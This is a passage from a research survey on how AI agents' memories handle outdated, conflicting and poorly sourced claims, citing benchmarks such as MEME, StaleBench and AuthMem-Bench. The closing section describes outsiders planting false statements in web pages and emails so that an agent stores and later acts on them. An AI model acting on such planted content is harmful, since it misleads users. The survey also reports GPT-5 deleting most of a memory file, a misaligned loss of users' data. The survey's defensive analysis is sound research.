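Opus 4.7 did better because of what it wrote in the file. When a user explained a rule, Opus recorded it on a separate line, such as "Contingency: if health condition changes, exercise routine becomes yoga 2x/week". When the user later said their tendinitis had cleared up, Opus checked these lines and wrote the new routine into the file. If no rule covered a change, it removed the dependent facts and noted that the user needed to confirm them. This is close to Doyle's method, with the rules written in plain English. Because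 the new value is already in the file, a later search can find it without any reasoning.

Using Opus cost about $1.52 per history, roughly 23 times as much as using GPT-4.1-mini. In the conference version of the paper, the ratio was about 70. Opus also lost details as it reorganised the file. Exact recall fell from 95% to 60%, and accuracy on questions about a fact's full history fell from 70% to 20%. These figures come from 20 histories. Three further runs on the same histories, with a newer model writing the answers, averaged 38% on Cascade and 43% on Absence.

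Opus 4.7 made no such difference inside Mem0 or Graphiti, where neither score exceeded 4%. Both systems break text into short facts or links, and they lost the contingencies in doing so. GPT-5, maintaining the same kind of text file, scored 28% on Absence partly by accident. In one case it replaced a 4,440-character file with 236 characters about the latest session, deleting the entry on the user's commute and 31 others. When asked about the commute, the system replied that it didn't have that information, which the grader counted as recognising uncertainty.

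A stronger model may not need such notes if it receives the right evidence. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, gave models all the relevant messages from MEME in chronological order. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 82% on Cascade and 92% on Absence, while the older GPT-4o-mini scored 2% and 36%. When DeepSeek had to read the whole history, it scored 48% and 24%. With the eight memory and retrieval systems tested, it scored at most 9% on Cascade and 20% on Absence. The newer model can usually work out the consequences of a change, but neither searching the history nor reading all of it is a reliable way for it to find the change and the rule.

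MEME states its dependency rules outright, but nobody tells an agent that their choice of pharmacy depends on their address. The propagated conflicts in STALE also require models to supply this kind of general knowledge, and scores on them tend to be lower than on conflicts about a single attribute.

### PACMI: following links from a changed entry

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply truth maintenance to an agent's memory. Their system stores entries in a graph whose links show which entry supports which, and which decisions used them. When new evidence arrives, PACMI works as follows:

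1. A language model compares the evidence with up to six similar entries. If the evidence updates one of them, PACMI marks that entry as superseded.
2. PACMI follows the links outward. An entry that the superseded one supported becomes "needs verification", and a decision that used such an entry becomes "historical only".
3. If several paths reach the same entry, it keeps the more severe label. Entries that no path reaches stay active.
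4. When someone asks a question, the labels adjust the ranking of search results. For a question about the present, an active entry gains 0.12 and a superseded one loses 0.22. For a question about the past, superseded and historical entries gain 0.12.
5. A model checks whether the question assumes a superseded fact. If it does, PACMI adds the old and current facts to the prompt.

Suppose an agent learns that a hotel is sold out on 10 January. The entry saying it has rooms becomes superseded, the claim that it suits the trip needs verification, and the decision to book it becomes historical. An entry about the hotel's breakfast stays active, although its wording may be as similar to the new evidence as the wording of the other entries.

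Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases with three questions each: one about the present, one that assumed an outdated fact and one about the past. PACMI answered 99% of the questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative, a system modelled on A-MEM that links related notes. The whole difference came from the questions that assumed an outdated fact, where PACMI scored 97% and the alternative 71%.

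That result is weak evidence about whether following links helps. Without step 2, PACMI made 11 errors in 300 answers instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.057$). Without step 5, it gave wrong answers to half of the questions with an outdated assumption. Each case had only six old entries, and the search returned five results, so the model nearly always received the new evidence anyway. Following links might matter more in a store with thousands of entries.

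PACMI also received correct links from the people who built the test. Every entry that depended on the changed fact needed a new label, so the test couldn't show whether PACMI would retire a claim that was still true. The assistant's memory about the gym on Mill Road is such a claim, and PACMI would mark it as needing verification because the algorithm has no step that looks for other support.

### When the support goes but the conclusion stands

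Could a language model make that last check itself? Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The simplest task was to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. When A had 7 points, B had 9, C had 5, and B had priority, every model chose B.

The experimenters then withdrew the statement that B had priority and asked again. B was still the right choice because of its score, but the models answered correctly in only 46.7% of cases like this, where the withdrawal left the right answer unchanged. When the withdrawal did change the right answer, they were correct 93.1% of the time. Some models treated the candidate that lost priority as disqualified and compared only the other two.

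| Task | Answer should stay | Answer should change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 46.7% | 93.1% |
| Logic problems (FOLIO) | 30.9% | 81.3% |
| Logic problems (ProofWriter) | 28.6% | 42.3% |
| Tracking changes in a story (bAbI) | 64.5% | 56.4% |

Writing a short explanation before answering raised the figure from 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling five of the models to consider the remaining evidence raised accuracy by only 3.2 points on average in cases where the answer should stay the same. Fine-tuning on a task helped much more with that task, but the benefit carried over poorly to other tasks.

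Systems tested on MEME mostly failed to drop claims that had lost their support, while the models Park and colleagues tested often withdrew conclusions they should have kept. This is probably because Park and colleagues told the models about the lost support, whereas on MEME they had to notice it themselves. A memory system that finds an affected entry and asks a model whether it still holds may therefore make the model too likely to withdraw it. Park and colleagues didn't test the most capable models, so larger ones may handle this better.

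### Inferring the links, and having too many

The obvious remedy is to record what every entry depends on, but people rarely state these dependencies, so a model has to infer them. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes StateGraph, a system that does this, from much the same team as PACMI. StateGraph proposes links using cues such as a shared task, a plan based on some fact, or the word "because". For each proposed link, it uses a model to judge whether the dependent claim would still hold if its premise failed and everything else stayed the same. It retires a claim only if the claim would not hold and nothing else now supports it. If the dependency is weak, it marks the claim as uncertain.

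StateGraph's links were far from complete. Their F1 score, which falls with both missed and false links, was 61.7%, and the system never even proposed 37.5% of the true links. Its over-invalidation rate, which measures how often it retired claims that should have stood, was 5.2%. Removing the safeguards shows what excess links can do:

| Version | Over-invalidation |
|---|---|
| StateGraph | 5.2% |
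| Without checking each proposed link | 19.0% |
| Without looking for other support | 21.0% |
| Retiring everything the links reach | 25.0% |

StateGraph found the affected claims with an F1 score of 79.5%, compared with 64.3% for a reimplementation of CUPMEM, which searches for affected entries without storing links between them. But the StateGraph team wrote the test cases, of which there are only 50, and ran no significance tests.

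An incomplete set of links between facts and conclusions may be enough if it includes the right ones. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) simulated a supply-chain assistant that received 24 facts, six of them wrong, and stored yes-or-no conclusions drawn from them. In one set of runs, 2,630 conclusions depended on facts that were later corrected, but only 682 of these conclusions needed to change.

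When a language model recorded which facts supported each conclusion, its links covered only about half of the dependent conclusions in the longest chains, but they still reached 95–100% of the wrong ones. The same number of equally accurate links chosen at random reached about two-thirds of the wrong conclusions.

Chae and colleagues explain this with the idea of a certificate. Let $x$ be the current values of the facts that a rule $f$ uses. A subset $S$ of those facts is a certificate if their values alone fix the result, whatever values $z$ the other facts take:

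$$f(x_S, z) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z$$

The assistant's entry about the gym holds if she lives nearby or her employer pays, so the employer's payment is enough to serve as a certificate by itself. The assistant can therefore leave out the link from her address to the gym entry, which avoids an unnecessary check when she moves. If her employer stops paying, the assistant has to recheck the entry using her current address as well. Chae and colleagues prove that this method always keeps conclusions consistent with the stored facts, provided that the agent draws each conclusion correctly, records a certificate for it and recomputes from all the inputs.

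Links work less well if the assistant keeps them only when changing that one fact would change the conclusion. If either reason alone is enough to justify the gym, changing just one leaves the conclusion the same, so the assistant would record no links. Links recorded this way reached 83–85% of the wrong conclusions.

These results come from a favourable setting, since the model saw the rule and all its inputs when it recorded the links. But recording the links still took about 100,000 tokens per simulation with one model and 12,500 with another, and saved at most about 2,500 tokens of repair. A program that knew the rules could record the links with very little computation.

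An agent can sometimes avoid the problem by not storing conclusions. In another of Chae and colleagues' tests, an update had made a stored intermediate answer wrong. Keeping that answer reduced one model's accuracy from 92% to 55% and another's from 97% to 76%. Deleting it restored accuracy to the level of an agent that had never stored it. An assistant could look up the nearest pharmacy each time someone asks instead of storing the answer.

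### Explicit links or stronger models

StateGraph provides the most direct comparison so far of the same model with and without a graph. Reading the full history without the graph, the model scored 64.2% on claims one step from the change and 25.7% on claims three or more steps away. With the graph, it scored 82.7% and 75.1%, using about 1.7 times as many tokens. Bao and colleagues' results favour stronger models over links, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash needed no links once it had the relevant messages. Opus 4.7 on MEME combined both approaches, since it took a strong model to write useful dependencies in the file.

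A decisive test would use memory stores with thousands of entries from real conversations, including many unstated dependencies and many claims that remain true after a change. It would run several generations of models under four conditions with the same token budget: searching the original messages without links, using links the models inferred themselves, using correct links, and using links with a known share of errors. Wang, Liu and colleagues call for comparing the last three conditions. The test should count true claims that the agent retires as well as false ones that it keeps.

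If correct dependency links stop helping as models improve, developers can drop them and work on search instead. If correct links keep helping but inferred ones don't, the problem is in how the links are inferred, and it would make sense to record dependencies when the agent forms a conclusion and still has its reasons available.

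## Does an outdated claim do harm when the current one is beside it?

A memory that keeps every version of a fact often gives the reader both Room A and Room B. Old entries only take up space if the reader reliably picks the current room, and deleting them risks losing something true. But if the old entry sometimes leads the reader to the wrong answer, the agent needs a way to keep outdated versions out of the prompt as well as find the current fact.

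Models also tend to do worse when they have more to read, so a fair test has to separate the effect of outdated text from the effect of extra text.

### The equal-size test

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, tested this on 74 questions from the shortest list in FactConsolidation, the task with numbered facts and made-up replacements. For each question, they wrote two prompts of four statements. One contained the current statement and three unrelated ones, and the other replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version. The instructions explained the numbering and told the model to use only these statements.

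| Model | Current statement, three unrelated | Current, outdated, two unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 of 74 (100%) | 33 of 74 (44.6%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 74 of 74 (100%) | 65 of 74 (87.8%) |

In all 50 cases where the answer changed from right to wrong, the model gave the outdated value. For example, both models named Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* when they saw only the current statement, which named him, but switched to Pierre Beaumarchais when the older statement was also there. No answer changed from wrong to right.

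Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the 100 questions for that list fell from 45% to 32% when a keyword search returned about 34 statements instead of 4, even though the results always included the current statement. The smaller search had already returned the outdated versions, so the extra errors came from adding other statements around an unresolved conflict. Accuracy fell from 25.7% to 12.2% on questions with an outdated version and from 100% to 88.5% on the others. Accuracy on a longer list fell similarly, from 69% to 58%.

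The size of the effect depends on the model and the prompt. Both models are small, and Qwen3-14B ran with its reasoning mode off. With an earlier prompt that encouraged the reply "unknown", Qwen2.5-7B scored 52.7% without the outdated statement and 12.2% with it.

### Outdated claims that match common knowledge

In FactConsolidation, models are unusually prone to choosing the outdated statement, because it is often true in the real world and so matches what they learned in training. For example, one list says that the capital of France is Paris and later says that it is Harare. Without any statements to read, Qwen2.5-7B gave the benchmark's expected answer to none of the 74 questions.

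Even without the older statement in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B answered the question about France with "Harare (from statement 171, replaced by a false statement) Paris". The scoring program counted this as correct because the answer contains "Harare".

Training alone doesn't explain the errors, since both models accepted the made-up facts when nothing in the prompt contradicted them. But a sentence that agrees with what a model learned in training may influence it more than a sentence about a meeting room that wasn't in its training data. Poikarayil and colleagues say that reversing the order of the two versions or using unfamiliar names would distinguish between these explanations.

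In Qin and Lu's simulated household, Qwen3-4B, a smaller model than either of these, rarely made a mistake after two changes of location when each entry had a number. The objects were invented, so the model could not have learned their locations in training. Most personal facts are also absent from training, so the 55-point drop probably overstates the danger for them, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The drop may be realistic for public facts, because a model may have learned the outdated claim in training, such as the name of a chief executive who was replaced after training ended.

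### The same first result, but different answers

Most retrieval scores would miss this kind of harm. One common score counts how often the current version comes first, and another counts how often it appears in the top five. Neither accounts for the other results the reader sees.

Murshed showed how much this can matter by comparing two policies on StaleBench's 468 test questions. Both matched names in the question and ranked the newest match first. One kept every version of each fact, while the other overwrote old versions. They returned the same first result for every question and differed only in results two to five.

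Two models then answered from the five results, without seeing any dates. Qwen2.5-14B got 98.3% right when the store had overwritten old versions and 32.7% when it had kept them. GLM-4.6 got 97.9% and 68.4%. Without any retrieved statements, Qwen2.5-14B scored 8.8% and GLM-4.6 scored 24.4%, so they weren't simply recalling the answers from training.

The policy that kept everything did as well as the other on the first retrieval score and slightly better on the second, because it never discards the current version. Murshed's contamination measure does distinguish them. For a question $q$, let $T_k(q)$ be the top $k$ results, $C_q$ the stored statements with the current value and $O_q$ those with an outdated one. Contamination is the share of questions whose results include both:

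$$\text{contamination@}k = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \mathbf{1}\big[\,T_k(q) \cap C_q \neq \emptyset \;\text{ and }\; T_k(q) \cap O_q \neq \emptyset\,\big]$$

For the top five results, it was 99.8% for the policy that kept every version and 0% for the one that overwrote them.

A low contamination score isn't always good, though. A search that returned only the outdated claim, Room A, would have no contamination because nothing in its results would contradict it, but the readers almost never answered correctly when they saw only an outdated statement. Developers therefore also need to check how often the results include the current version.

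Murshed also checked whether each measure ranked pairs of policies in the same order as the readers' accuracy. Counting how often the current version came first gave the wrong order in 13 of 42 comparisons. Contamination gave the wrong order in 2 and couldn't separate the policies in 8. Removing the deliberately contaminated policy and the pairs with nearly equal reader accuracy left 24 comparisons. Counting got 3 of these wrong and contamination got none wrong, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.25$).

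The same problem appeared in a real product, the earlier release of Mem0. Murshed matched the name in each question and moved all the memories about that name to the top. The current version came first more often, but correct answers fell from 72.0% to 57.3% because the top five contained more versions of the same fact. Keeping only the newest memory for each name raised correct answers to 90.0%.

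### Showing the year

In these comparisons, the reader had almost no way to tell which statement was current. If two undated statements name different teams for Peter Sagan, even an excellent reader may have to guess. The low scores therefore show what happens when a system hides the dates, not that readers ignore them.

Murshed repeated the experiment with the year beside each statement:

| Policy | Current version first | Contamination | Correct without years (Qwen / GLM) | Correct with years (Qwen / GLM) |
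|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search, keep everything | 46.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% / 61.1% | 95.9% / 95.7% |
| Similarity search, newer of top two first | 92.5% | 97.4% | 32.9% / 67.7% | 95.7% / 94.4% |
| Overwrite similar statements | 85.9% | 13.7% | 87.4% / 87.2% | 92.9% / 91.5% |
| Name matching, keep everything | 98.9% | 99.8% | 32.7% / 68.4% | 98.3% / 95.7% |
| Name matching, overwrite | 98.9% | 0% | 98.3% / 97.9% | 98.3% / 97.2% |

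Adding the year closed the gap between the two name-matching policies for Qwen2.5-14B and reduced it to 1.5 points for GLM-4.6. Plain similarity search with years, which doesn't have to detect when two statements are about the same fact, did better than a store that overwrote similar statements. That store sometimes deletes the current version of a fact, which adding a date can't restore.

These results support keeping old entries, at least when there are few versions and the dates are right. About 90% of the facts had only two versions. For 42 facts with two outdated values, Murshed put the current statement between the two outdated ones, and Qwen2.5-14B got 26.2% right without years and 95.2% with them.

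The equal-size test seems to contradict this, since its models had serial numbers and a rule for using them but still chose outdated values. The difference may be due to the smaller models, a tendency to favor common knowledge, or the fact that a year is easier to interpret than a serial number. Nobody has varied these factors separately.

### The order of the statements

The order of the statements also matters when the prompt doesn't include dates. Murshed gave the readers one current and one outdated statement about each fact and varied which came first:

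| Statements in the prompt | Qwen2.5-14B | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Current only | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| Current, then outdated | 31.4% | 59.2% |
| Outdated, then current | 85.0% | 63.7% |

Qwen2.5-14B tends to choose whichever version comes last. This explains why, in the previous table, moving newer statements to the front lowered its accuracy from 55.8% to 32.9%. The move doubled the share of questions with the current version first, but it left the outdated statement closer to the question. When Murshed reversed the order of the same five results, accuracy rose to 70.3%.

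Putting the newest entry last is therefore an easy improvement for this model. For GLM-4.6, the difference between the two orders was small enough to be due to chance, yet one outdated statement still lowered its score by at least 35 points. Reordering entries doesn't replace dating them or removing outdated ones.

With plain similarity search, reversing the order of the results changed 213 of Qwen2.5-14B's 468 answers, although its overall accuracy barely moved. With overwriting by name, it changed none. Developers who want an agent's answers to stay the same when the prompt format changes therefore have a reason to remove old versions, even if average accuracy looks acceptable.

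### When a value has changed many times

A home address may change a few times in a decade, while a task's status or a patient's blood pressure can change several times a day. Psychologists call it proactive interference when older memories make a newer one harder to recall. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested language models for a similar effect.

They gave each model a long stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" followed later by "visual art: Basquiat", and asked for the latest value in each category. The number of updates per category, $n$, ranged from 3 to 400. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of $n$:

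$$\text{accuracy} \approx \alpha - \beta \log n$$

Scores fell by about the same number of points each time the number of updates doubled. When there were few updates, most wrong answers were earlier values from the same category. With very many updates, models increasingly gave values that weren't in the stream.

More updates also make the prompt longer, so Wang and Sun ran another version of the test with a fixed prompt length. Every category received the same number of updates, and only the number of categories the model was asked about varied. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly always right about two categories but scored below 5% when it had to report all 46. Length alone can't explain that drop. The result is also reassuring for an agent that needs only one fact at a time, which is a much easier task.

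Telling models to forget earlier values helped little, raising accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 updates. Wrong answers clustered among the values given just before the instruction. Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a fake exchange, made up of a question about the current values and an invented reply, and then presenting the remaining updates as a new task. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45. But the break reduces the influence of everything before it, including facts that haven't changed.

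Those experiments ended in May 2025. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, ran a similar test on 39 models, including newer ones. Average accuracy at recalling the latest value fell from 94% when each category had three values to 3% when it had 300. But the models differed greatly. On a score that combines accuracy at every number of values tested, with a maximum of about 188, Claude 4.5 Opus got 170 and OpenAI's o1 got 22, although o1 was among the best models at recalling the first value in each category.

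Wang and Sun had found that larger models resisted interference better, but Chattaraj and Raj found almost no relationship between a model's size and its accuracy on the latest value. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save computer memory, may also matter. It amplifies this interference, according to the full title of *Compress and Forget*, which tested models with up to 96 updates per attribute (*Compress and Forget* (2026)).

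The steepest losses in these studies have little relevance to most personal facts. No fact in StaleBench had more than six values. When a value changes every day, a program can select the latest reading so that a model doesn't have to read through hundreds of old ones.

### Contradictory statements in long texts

An old claim may also appear in many entries while its replacement appears in only one. Someone who lived in Seattle for ten years may have mentioned it in dozens of conversations before moving to Portland last week. Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, found that such repetition strongly influences models.

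One study inserted three incompatible answers to a question, such as the capital of an invented country, into texts of up to 5,000 words. Nothing indicated which answer was right, so a careful reader would report the disagreement. Across ten models, 82.6% of responses gave only one answer. In the eight open models, stating an answer five times instead of once multiplied the odds that a model would favour it by 2.3 to 63. The effect of an answer's position in the text varied by model.

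Because the names were invented, these results show that models can settle a conflict arbitrarily even when common knowledge doesn't influence them. Kurfalı (2026) calls this behavior "conflict blindness" and distinguishes it from hallucination, because part of the text supports the answer.

Stronger models gave mixed results. In a preliminary test on 50 texts, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 consistently noticed the contradiction and usually declined to choose between the claims. But in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) found that the newer GPT-5.2 almost never mentioned a contradiction. They put two different names for, say, a company's chief executive into collections of news articles. GPT-5.2 gave both names in none of 2,400 responses with collections of about 1,000 words, and in 13 of 2,400 with collections of about 25,000 words.

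The prompt probably explains part of this, because it told the model to answer with only the full name. GPT-5.2 also ran at its lowest reasoning setting. When Östling and Kurfalı removed that instruction from the prompt in some of their tests, models reported more conflicts but still missed most of them. A memory agent can be restricted in a similar way when it fills in a form with one field for the room.

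### When to remove old versions and when to add dates

The harm in these experiments comes from what the model is given to read, so an agent can avoid it without deleting anything. If the agent recognises that the two room entries are about the same fact, it can keep both in its store and pass only Room B to the model that books the projector.

Dates are probably enough when a fact has only a few versions, the dates are reliable and the developer has tested the reader with dated entries. They are also safer than automatic removal when the system often confuses one fact with another. But the dates have to be in the prompt, and neither Mem0 release that Murshed tested returned the date when a fact became true. Developers using those releases would have had to store it themselves.

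Filtering out old versions matters more when entries have no dates, when a value has changed dozens of times, or when the reader is a small model that hasn't been shown to handle dates. It is also a sensible precaution for public facts that changed after the model was trained, and for old claims that appear in many entries. A store with a size limit may have to delete some old versions anyway.

None of this shows how much a single outdated entry, marked with its date, harms a current frontier model's answers. To find out, researchers could repeat the equal-size test with invented people and places, so that training doesn't favour either value. Each question would appear with the current entry alone and with 1, 5 or 50 outdated ones added, and unrelated entries would keep the prompts the same length. In one condition the entries would have no dates, in another they would have dates, and in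 a third the outdated ones would be labelled as superseded. *Knowing the Store* (2026) has already tested recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with a summary that names superseded records, and that format could be a fourth condition. Researchers would also vary the order of the entries, the reasoning setting and whether the model may report a conflict.

The test would need far more than 74 questions. If an outdated entry changed 1% of answers from right to wrong and none the other way, a 74-question test would probably show one such error or none. A thousand questions would show about ten, enough to rule out chance ($p \approx 0.002$). If frontier models made no more errors with dated old entries than without them, developers could leave those entries in the prompt. If old entries still caused extra errors despite dates and labels, agents should filter them out before the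 model reads them.

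## Is the newest claim the one to trust?

Dating memory entries and filtering out old versions both rely on the assumption that the latest claim is right, as do most memory systems. In Yadav's MemStrata, for example, when a new assertion gives a different value for the same subject and relation, a fixed rule retires the older value without using a model to compare the two claims.

Trusting the newest claim often works, because people tend to mention a fact, such as a meeting's room, when it has changed. The rule also did well on Murshed's StaleBench, but facts there arrive in the order they become true. In ordinary use, an agent's memory also receives old news, mistakes and jokes, so the newest claim can be outdated or false.

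### Late reports and wrong clocks

Suppose that on Wednesday the organiser moves the planning meeting to Room B. If a colleague who missed the change says on Thursday that it is in Room A, the newest claim is wrong. Dates can also mislead. If someone imports old notes from another app and the import stamps them all with today's date, a note from last year will look as if it were written today.

To measure these effects, Murshed scrambled the dates on StaleBench's statements, their arrival order, or both. The table shows how often the top result gave the current value.

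| Policy | Nothing scrambled | Dates scrambled | Arrival order scrambled | Both scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity search | 46.4% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Similarity search, later-dated of top two first | 92.5% | 48.4% | 92.5% | 44.9% |
| Overwrite with whatever arrives last | 97.2% | 97.2% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| Overwrite only if the new date is later | 97.2% | 48.8% | 97.2% | 45.0% |

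Each policy relies on one signal of which entry is newest, and it does no better than plain similarity search when that signal is scrambled. The third policy ignores dates, so wrong dates don't affect it, but it fails when statements arrive out of order. Showing the dates to the model that reads the entries worked well when the dates were right, but like sorting by date, it depends on their being right.

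In a less extreme test than scrambling everything, the final version of some facts arrived before the version it replaced, as in the colleague's late report. When this happened to 10% of facts, the score for overwriting with the latest arrival fell from 97.2% to 87.5%, and at 25% it fell to 72.9%. The score for overwriting only when the arriving version had a later date than the stored one stayed at 97.2%.

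When an old claim arrives late, an overwriting store also replaces the current claim with it and keeps no record of the conflict. Murshed's contamination measure stayed at zero throughout.

Recording when each claim became true, as Zep does, helps only if the agent can find that date. A message such as "it's in Room A, by the way" doesn't include that date, and an extractor that fills in the date of the message will repeat the mistake of trusting a claim because it was stated last.

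### Values that return, and remarks nobody meant

A meeting can also move from Room A to Room B and back. A recency rule handles this if the store records the move back. Mem0's current process discards a new fact whose text exactly matches a stored one, so it could drop the second "planning meeting is in Room A" as a duplicate and leave Room B as the newest entry.

Other new claims were never meant to last. After a bad morning, a user may write "I'm never taking a meeting before noon again". If an extractor stores this as a preference, the entry will have a correct date and a reliable source, and it will replace years of evidence that the user likes mornings. StaleBench's templated facts contain no remarks like this. An assistant could wait for a second sign of the new preference before changing a lasting one, but it would then be slower to notice real changes.

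### When an outdated note looks newer

*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tests whether a model follows the date on an outdated note when the prompt also contains the current answer. Hu and Ramachandran wrote 300 short scenarios, such as booking a room or choosing an airline, each with three possible actions. They tested four sizes of Qwen3, an open model family, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

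The scenarios form two suites of 150. In the Benefit suite, the model needs its memory, for example to know which airline a user means by "book my usual airline." In the Safety suite, an authoritative source such as a room calendar always supplies the right answer, so the model could do the task without memory.

Hu and Ramachandran define two measures. Reliance is how often the model's action $\hat{a}$ matches the outdated value:

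$$\text{reliance} = P(\hat{a} = a_{\text{stale}})$$

The second is the change in accuracy compared with having no memory at all:

$$\Delta_{\text{mem}} = \text{accuracy with the memory} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

Net harm means that $\Delta_{\text{mem}}$ is negative, so the model would do better without the memory. Reliance and harm can differ a lot. A model that always follows an outdated note has a reliance of 100%, but the harm depends on how well it would have done without the note.

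In the Benefit suite, the models followed an outdated note 92–100% of the time, which is unsurprising because the prompt contained no other information about the user's airline. Without a memory, they guessed and were right 35–37% of the time. With the outdated note, their accuracy fell to roughly zero, a net harm of 33 to 37 points. When the memory held both the outdated and the correct value, the two smaller models chose the outdated value half the time, and the two larger models almost never did.

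The Safety suite tests whether a model ignores a note that it doesn't need. Hu and Ramachandran made the outdated note look more trustworthy in stages, partly by giving it a later date. These are the reliance figures:

| Model | Plain outdated note | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19% | 48% | 43% | 63% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 43% | 45% | 72% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 9% | 83% | 93% |
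| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 2% | 94% | 100% |

Qwen3-8B never followed the plain note and always followed the level 3 note, which reduced its accuracy from 100% without a memory to 0%. In one scenario, the calendar listed Room B, a note with a later date listed Room A, and the model chose Room A.

That choice is more reasonable than the score makes it look. A person who saw a calendar entry from Monday and a note from Tuesday might also suspect that the meeting had moved, but the test counts the calendar as right by definition. The test shows that a capable small model will trust a newer source over one that the developer considers authoritative.

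### Label, date, source and position

Hu and Ramachandran then varied four features of the outdated note separately. They removed or kept its "notes" label, dated it after or before the current information, gave it an official-sounding or a plain source, and put it first or last. Every combination appeared, which made 16 versions of each scenario. The effect of a feature is the average reliance in the eight versions that have it minus the average in the eight that don't:

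| Change to the outdated note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label removed | +23 points | +39 | +30 | +32 |
| Later date | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Official source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| Placed first | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

The date had the largest effect on the two larger models, and about twice as much effect on the 8B model as on the smallest. Reliance on the note jumped as soon as it was a day newer than the current information and hardly rose after that. Restoring the label removed the jump. In a separate check, the larger models read the dates correctly, so they could tell which item was newer. They seem to have favored newer information more consistently than the small models did.

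Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters responded to the date in the same direction, by 53 and 41 points. Only Qwen showed the reversal in the last row. These figures are averages over the other three features. Hu and Ramachandran didn't analyse how the features combine, though the combination may matter a good deal at level 3.

The problem also occurs with documents. When the same wrong item appeared as a document instead of a memory, the three smaller models trusted it more, and the 8B model trusted both about equally.

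### Two remedies for small models

The study compared two ways of helping the reader. One added the source and date to each item. The other removed the outdated item before the model saw the prompt. The figures show accuracy:

| Prompt | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both items, unmarked | 49% | 43% | 37% | 41% |
| Both items, with source and date | 79% | 72% | 90% | 95% |
| Outdated item removed | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

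Sources and dates were nearly enough for the larger models to resolve the conflict, but the smaller ones needed the outdated item removed from the prompt. The experimenters could remove it without error because they knew which item was outdated. A real system would have to work that out and could remove the wrong one.

In a further test, the calendar's answer was marked as authoritative when the outdated note was one day newer. This reduced reliance on the note by 42 points for the 4B model and 33 for the 8B, but by 6 points or less for the other two. A written instruction to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes made matters worse. The instruction doesn't cover cases where the newest source isn't the authoritative one, as happened here.

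All the models in the study are small by current standards, so it doesn't show how a frontier model would treat the later-dated note. Its scenarios come from 33 template families. The calendar was text in the prompt, so no model had to call a tool or decide whether to check it. Turning on reasoning mode didn't reduce reliance, but Hu and Ramachandran tried this only in the Benefit suite, where the models had no better evidence to reason from.

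### Who made the claim

A system can rank a well-sourced entry above a newer one only if it has a record of where each came from, and memory systems often lose that information. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens with a benchmark called AuthMem-Bench. The benchmark adds seven kinds of claim to each of 50 customer-service conversations, with two versions of each claim, making 350 pairs. In one version, the user states the claim. In the other, it comes from a source that doesn't entitle the agent to act on it, such as a third party's report. For example, "The user lives in Seattle" can justify changing a customer's profile if the customer wrote it, but not if it appeared in someone else's message.

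Zhan and colleagues tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions, five of them adapted from systems such as Mem0, Graphiti and Letta, on seven models. Of the 49 combinations, 48 stored at least some claims from the weaker sources as memories that implied more authority than the source had. The other combination stored none of these claims. On average, the systems left out 74% of the claims, stored 17.8% with too much authority and stored 8.2% correctly, so about two-thirds of the claims they stored carried too much authority.

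The next test gave models a stored claim and a task that depended on it:

| What the model saw | Acted without authority | Acted when it had authority |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim with a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Claim with an authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Claim with both source and label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

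When given only the claim, the models acted equally often in both cases because nothing in the prompt distinguished them. A general warning made them act less often in both cases, and only an explicit label made them selective about when to act. In a full pipeline where a model traced each memory to its source and the system attached the label, unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero and the task success rate stayed at about 40%.

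AuthMem-Bench shows that the information needed to choose sensibly between two conflicting entries is often lost by the time they conflict. It doesn't test the choice itself, because each conversation contains only one version of the claim.

Authority is also different from truth, and it depends on how the information is used. AuthMem-Bench treats everything from a tool as unendorsed, while the Safety suite treats the calendar as always right. Both policies make sense, because a calendar is good evidence that Room B is free on Thursday but no evidence that the user wants to book it.

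### False claims planted by outsiders

People outside an organisation can exploit a preference for new claims by putting false statements in the web pages, emails and shared files that an agent reads. If the agent stores such a statement, it becomes the newest entry on its subject, and a recency rule favours it over everything the user said before. It may then affect a task weeks later, when nobody remembers the original document.

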